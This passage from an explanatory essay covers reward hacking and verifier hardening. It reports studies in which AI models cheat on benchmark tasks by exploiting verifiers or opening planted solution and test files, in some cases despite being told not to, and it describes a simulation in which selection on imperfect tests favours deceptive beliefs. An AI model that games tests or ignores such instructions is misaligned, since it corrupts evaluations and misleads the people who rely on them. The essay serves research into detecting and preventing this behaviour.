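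The share rose to 34.7 percent because harmful beliefs with good signals, which help a model pass, replaced harmful beliefs with bad signals. The models were about as harmful overall as before selection. With no correlation, about half of all beliefs should be harmful both before and after selection, and the average true value did stay close to zero.

In a more elaborate version, the beliefs came from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 in both value and signal, neutral beliefs averaged 0.1 in value and 0.2 in signal, and deceptive beliefs averaged −0.7 in value and 0.7 in signal. The test could not distinguish the benign cluster from the deceptive one because their average signals were the same. Selection worked mainly against neutral beliefs, so the other two clusters both made up a larger share of those that remained.

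Deceptive beliefs made up 31.8 percent of the final population when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the starting beliefs, and 55.3 percent when it supplied 50 percent. The average true value reached about zero when the three clusters were equally large.

The rise from 10 to 32 percent overstates the effect of selection because the two figures count different things. The 10 percent includes only the deceptive cluster, while the 32 percent includes every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, even those from other clusters. If values and signals were uncorrelated within each cluster and had a standard deviation of 1, and the other two clusters were equally large, about 26 percent of all beliefs would have met the broader definition at the start. Selection would then account for a rise of about 6 points instead of 22.

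Mutation made a larger difference to the scores. Eicher let models swap some of their inherited beliefs for random new ones, which resembles a developer revising a model between tests. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from 0.698 without mutation to 0.962 with it. The average true value did not improve, and among models with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). Mutation supplied more beliefs to select among, but because the test could not distinguish good beliefs from deceptive ones, only the score rose.

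Eicher then tested several ways to reduce deception against an unchanged baseline. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and the average true value fell by 0.060. Gradually improving the evaluators, so that the signal tracked true value more closely, lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Eicher points out that a developer under commercial pressure might not accept this loss.

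The best result came from combining better evaluators, mutation and tests that change. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, the average true value rose by 0.122, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. Better evaluators and mutation might have done as well without the changing tests, which lowered true value when used alone.

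The simulation is a toy model, since real AI models do not consist of separate beliefs whose fixed values add up, and real developers differ in what they look for. Its models also could not learn anything about the evaluators, so it cannot show how often repeated selection leads to deliberate deception. It does suggest that rejecting more models, or rejecting them more strictly, is a poor substitute for a test that tracks what people want.

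## Handing these choices to AI systems

Tests need repeated repair to stay close to what people want, and AI systems have begun to do that work. They also watch training runs and try changes to the training recipe. The engineer at the payroll company could hand over her whole repair cycle, from noticing a suspicious score to restarting the run. Anything the finished model revealed about the company would then depend on what she had written down beforehand, and anything it revealed about people in general on the AI systems she had put in charge.

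### The hacker-fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks from five collections. The models could not see the verifiers' code, yet they earned full marks without doing the work on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. The researchers then built a loop that repairs such verifiers without human involvement. A language model can fill each of the loop's three roles of hacker, fixer and solver.

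Before the first round, the solver attempts the original task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker reads the task and the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It has three attempts, and the later ones can draw on earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer studies the successful attempt and edits a copy of the verifier to reject it. If it concludes that the hacker did the task after all, it changes nothing.
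3. The solver does the task honestly. If the patched verifier accepts the solution, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and passes a record of the failure to the fixer.

The patched verifier is attacked again in the next round, and the process runs for up to ten rounds. Fixers can also share repairs to grading code that several tasks use.

Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer, and tested the results against stronger models that could not see the verifier. They ran the loop for about a day on the 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast programs for graphics processors. The tasks all use the same verifier, so the team tested its final version on one task. The success rate of attacks fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. When the attackers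 received descriptions of published exploits, their success rates fell from 62 and 44 percent, respectively, to zero.

But the final verifier also rejected every honest solution in the test. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of loading custom code, so the loop did not detect that a patch had blocked this method. One fixer found and repaired the fault, but later rounds imported the faulty patch again from other tasks. The researchers had to order an extra repair after the loop finished. After that repair, the verifier accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 percent of Claude's, and the attacks still failed.

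The second trial used a language model as the solver on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39 to 17 percent without hints, and from 50 to 39 percent with hints from exploits people had devised. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. For example, in a task about debugging a statistical model, a new check caught programs that faked a result but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

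### Hardening by weaker models

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a more careful version, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues). They wanted to know whether today's models can prepare verifiers for stronger future models. The weaker model gets two advantages: more computing time and access to the verifier's code.

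The system first moves the verifier into a separate workspace that the agent can't access. Only files on a list can be transferred there for grading. A program drafts the list by running the reference solution and recording which files change, and the fixer can shorten it later.

They also added a judge to the loop. When the hacker earns the reward, the judge classifies the attempt as a real exploit, an honest solution or a reward it cannot explain. Honest solutions do not go to the fixer as exploits, because a patch against one would make the verifier worse. In the June audit, a quarter of the 4,848 attempts that passed were honest solutions, even though the models had been asked to cheat.

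A patch then has to pass three checks. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens a real requirement or changes what counts as finishing the task. The patched verifier must accept a stored collection of honest solutions. Finally, a solver must complete the task using only its description.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks and tested them against three stronger models. The figures are percentages of individual attempts, before and after hardening.

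| Model tested | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published hints | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

Honest work suffered much less than in June. But an attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 40 to 63 percent of attempts, so there were still many gaps the weaker model had not found or could not close. Across the study's three collections of tasks, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, all three further attempts failed on 201 of them.

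Repeating the cycle stopped more attacks than collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and making a single repair, with or without the three checks. After a single repair without the checks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 72.5 percent of attacks when it had the verifier's code, and only 83.0 percent of honest attempts passed. With the checks, 93.8 percent of honest attempts passed, but 83.3 percent of attacks succeeded. Under the full loop, 91.2 percent of honest attempts passed.

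The reported success rates also depend on GPT-5.6-Sol, which judged which attempts counted as exploits, including its own. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Sol also "autonomously post-trained" Luna, the model that did the hardening. If so, the two models may share some standards for what counts as cheating, and an exploit that both classify as legitimate would be neither repaired nor counted.

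### What people still supply

In both versions, people write the task statement, and the loop never changes it. If the statement asks for too little, even a perfect verifier will reward solutions that do too little, as with the date function that only had to avoid negative results. Some statements also ask for things the verifier cannot observe. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

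People usually also supply a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible and can affect how the verifier works. On KernelBench, it was the only example of honest work, so its narrowness made the verifier narrow too. In the October system, it also determines the first list of files allowed into the verifier's workspace.

The stopping rule determines how rare an exploit must be for the loop to miss it. If an exploit works in 1 percent of independent attempts, three attempts will all miss it 97 percent of the time. A training run that makes 500 attempts at the same task has a more than 99 percent chance of finding it, and the reward will then reinforce it. The limit on attacks therefore reflects how much cheating a developer will tolerate in exchange for lower costs.

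The definition of an exploit is the hardest part to write down. On KernelBench, for example, nothing in the verifier determines whether a program that gains speed through less precise arithmetic is cheating. Zhong and colleagues considered such programs arguably legitimate. A few of them had speed-ups between 10 and 12 times, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, instead of 10.

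Even the number of exploitable tasks depends on how people count them. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks in their audits, but the June paper places them in 323 of 1,968 tasks and the October paper in 409 of 1,860. For the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, the counts are 13 and 47, respectively. Since the hack totals match, the researchers probably grouped tasks or attributed hacks differently.

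### Exploits planted on purpose

A developer can do without a judge by deciding in advance exactly what counts as an exploit. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed a folder containing the solution and the tests in the agent's workspace for each of 89 tasks. A monitoring program flags any attempt in which the agent opens these files. The designers had to choose only two kinds of exploit, reading the solution and reading the tests, and a script made both possible in every task.

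Five models received different instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks with no warning, 15.9 percent with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and none with an instruction that ruled out files with solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8 percent) than without it (47.7 percent). Its rate was still 16.3 percent when the instruction named the folder and forbade reading it.

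These rates are lower limits, because the monitor can detect only planted exploits. They also depend on accepting the designers' definition of an exploit. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for, but the text that Roth and colleagues reproduce doesn't forbid opening them. In one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A person might call that cheating or sensible use of the available material. In another case, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the programs inside.

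A language model acting as judge must also decide such cases, and it may accept the same excuses. A model's ranking also depends on how cheating is defined. Roth and colleagues compared four models on several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 exploited the planted files most often, but it cheated the least of the four on a benchmark where the tests contradict the task description.

### Whether human information falls or moves

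Suppose the payroll company automates everything after the first run begins. The engineer writes the instructions, chooses the models for the loop and sets the stopping rule, and nobody intervenes again. Her choices are part of the starting setup, which determines every later action together with the random draws of the hacker, fixer, solver and judge. The outer loop then adds no information about what this company wants, just as a rule fixed in advance for choosing a checkpoint adds none, however much text the fixers write. In the KernelBench trial, the fixers contributed 171 sets of changes to the shared repairs in about a day. If each were 300 characters long, like the engineer's patches, they could carry up to 51,300 bits at one bit per character, more than four times her total for a year. Those bits could reveal nothing about the researchers' goals beyond what their setup had already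 fixed.

The setup now includes language models trained on human writing, and what they learned about people can affect every patch. Suppose a payroll company and a holiday planner give the loop the same description of a date function, and the judge must decide whether a program that is sometimes off by one day is acceptable. Given the same instructions and random draws, it will return the same verdict for both companies, based on what it learned about users in general. When the engineer made this decision herself, it carried about 0.3 bits of information about which kind of company she worked for. The automated decision carries none, but it can pass on general ideas about acceptable work.

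In the June audit, a judge that called three quarters of passing attempts exploits could convey at most 0.81 bits per verdict, which adds up to about 3,900 bits over 4,848 attempts. Most of those bits probably concerned the tasks, since whether a program does its job is often a matter of fact. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit by hand and found no false alarms. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent, and the check could not reveal exploits that the judge had failed to flag.

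Automating these choices can therefore reveal less about particular people but more about people in general. The increase matters most for a system that has trained only on formal problems. Planted exploits avoid this increase because a program can detect them without interpreting anything.

The researchers' own projects still needed people after the first results. Somebody noticed that the KernelBench verifier was rejecting honest solutions and ordered another repair. The October version then added a judge and stricter checks on patches. People had moved from repairing individual verifiers to repairing the procedure that repairs them. These interventions reveal little about this team's goals, because almost any developer would have wanted honest solutions to pass.

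A company that wants its preferences to count could have the loop refer doubtful cases to a person. The engineer might answer 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payslip may be one day short. Her answers would carry at most 20 bits, but nearly all of those bits could concern the company's goals, compared with only about 47 of 12,000 possible bits in the invented year of 40 patches. Referring cases this way works only if the judge recognizes which ones are doubtful, which again depends on its picture of what people care about.

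### Watching runs and choosing experiments

AI systems are much better at monitoring training runs than at some related work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own research, estimates that agents completed 79 percent of monitoring tasks without human help, compared with 35 percent of tasks in launching runs. The same report, as cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the figure at 29 percent for creating the environments in which models are trained and tested, which is close to writing verifiers.

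These percentages describe assignments that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warns that a rising success rate may not come only from better models, because researchers may have delegated different work as the models improved. An agent could also complete a monitoring task by correctly reporting a loss spike and leaving a person to decide whether to restart, so the 79 percent does not mean that agents decide what happens to four in five runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must correct.

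According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The figure counts code changes made for any purpose, and it combines changes that people partly wrote with changes that they only steered. It cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates for delegated tasks.

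In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts data from Google and OpenAI on a common scale, the time a task would take a person. Agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Both times are far shorter than a typical training run, but an agent can monitor a long run through many short checks.

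Other systems automate the search for better methods. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a prototype that generates and scores thousands of versions of a program. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports on Dream-RSI, which builds simulators from records of earlier searches. Agents can then try thousands of search strategies in these simulators without repeating the expensive experiments.

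Such a search needs a rule for what to keep. The agents that Bertran and colleagues used to improve models did well when the only feedback after attempt t was whether its validation score s_t satisfied

s_t > max(s₁, …, s_{t−1}).

An agent can keep a new version if it scores better on the validation set and otherwise return to the previous best. Once somebody has chosen the validation set and the score, preferences that the score does not measure cannot affect the choice. Zeng and colleagues' rule for keeping a patch is stricter. The patch must change something, satisfy the reviewer, accept the stored solutions and let the new solver pass. The first and third conditions are mechanical, but the second depends on a language model's reading of the task and the fourth on whether a model can still solve it. Agents in Tang and colleagues' AutoRL have more freedom because they can also change or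 restart a run, but people still control the objectives, the data and the budget.

People also still choose most of the ideas to test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026. People set the priorities, assessed the results and decided whether to develop or deploy a system. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI self-improvement with speeding up recent progress but said that human oversight would remain essential.

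The division of labour between people and AI systems is already changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the ideas behind two recent models came from. The pre-training researchers attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. They had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea had been their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in generating ideas for much longer.
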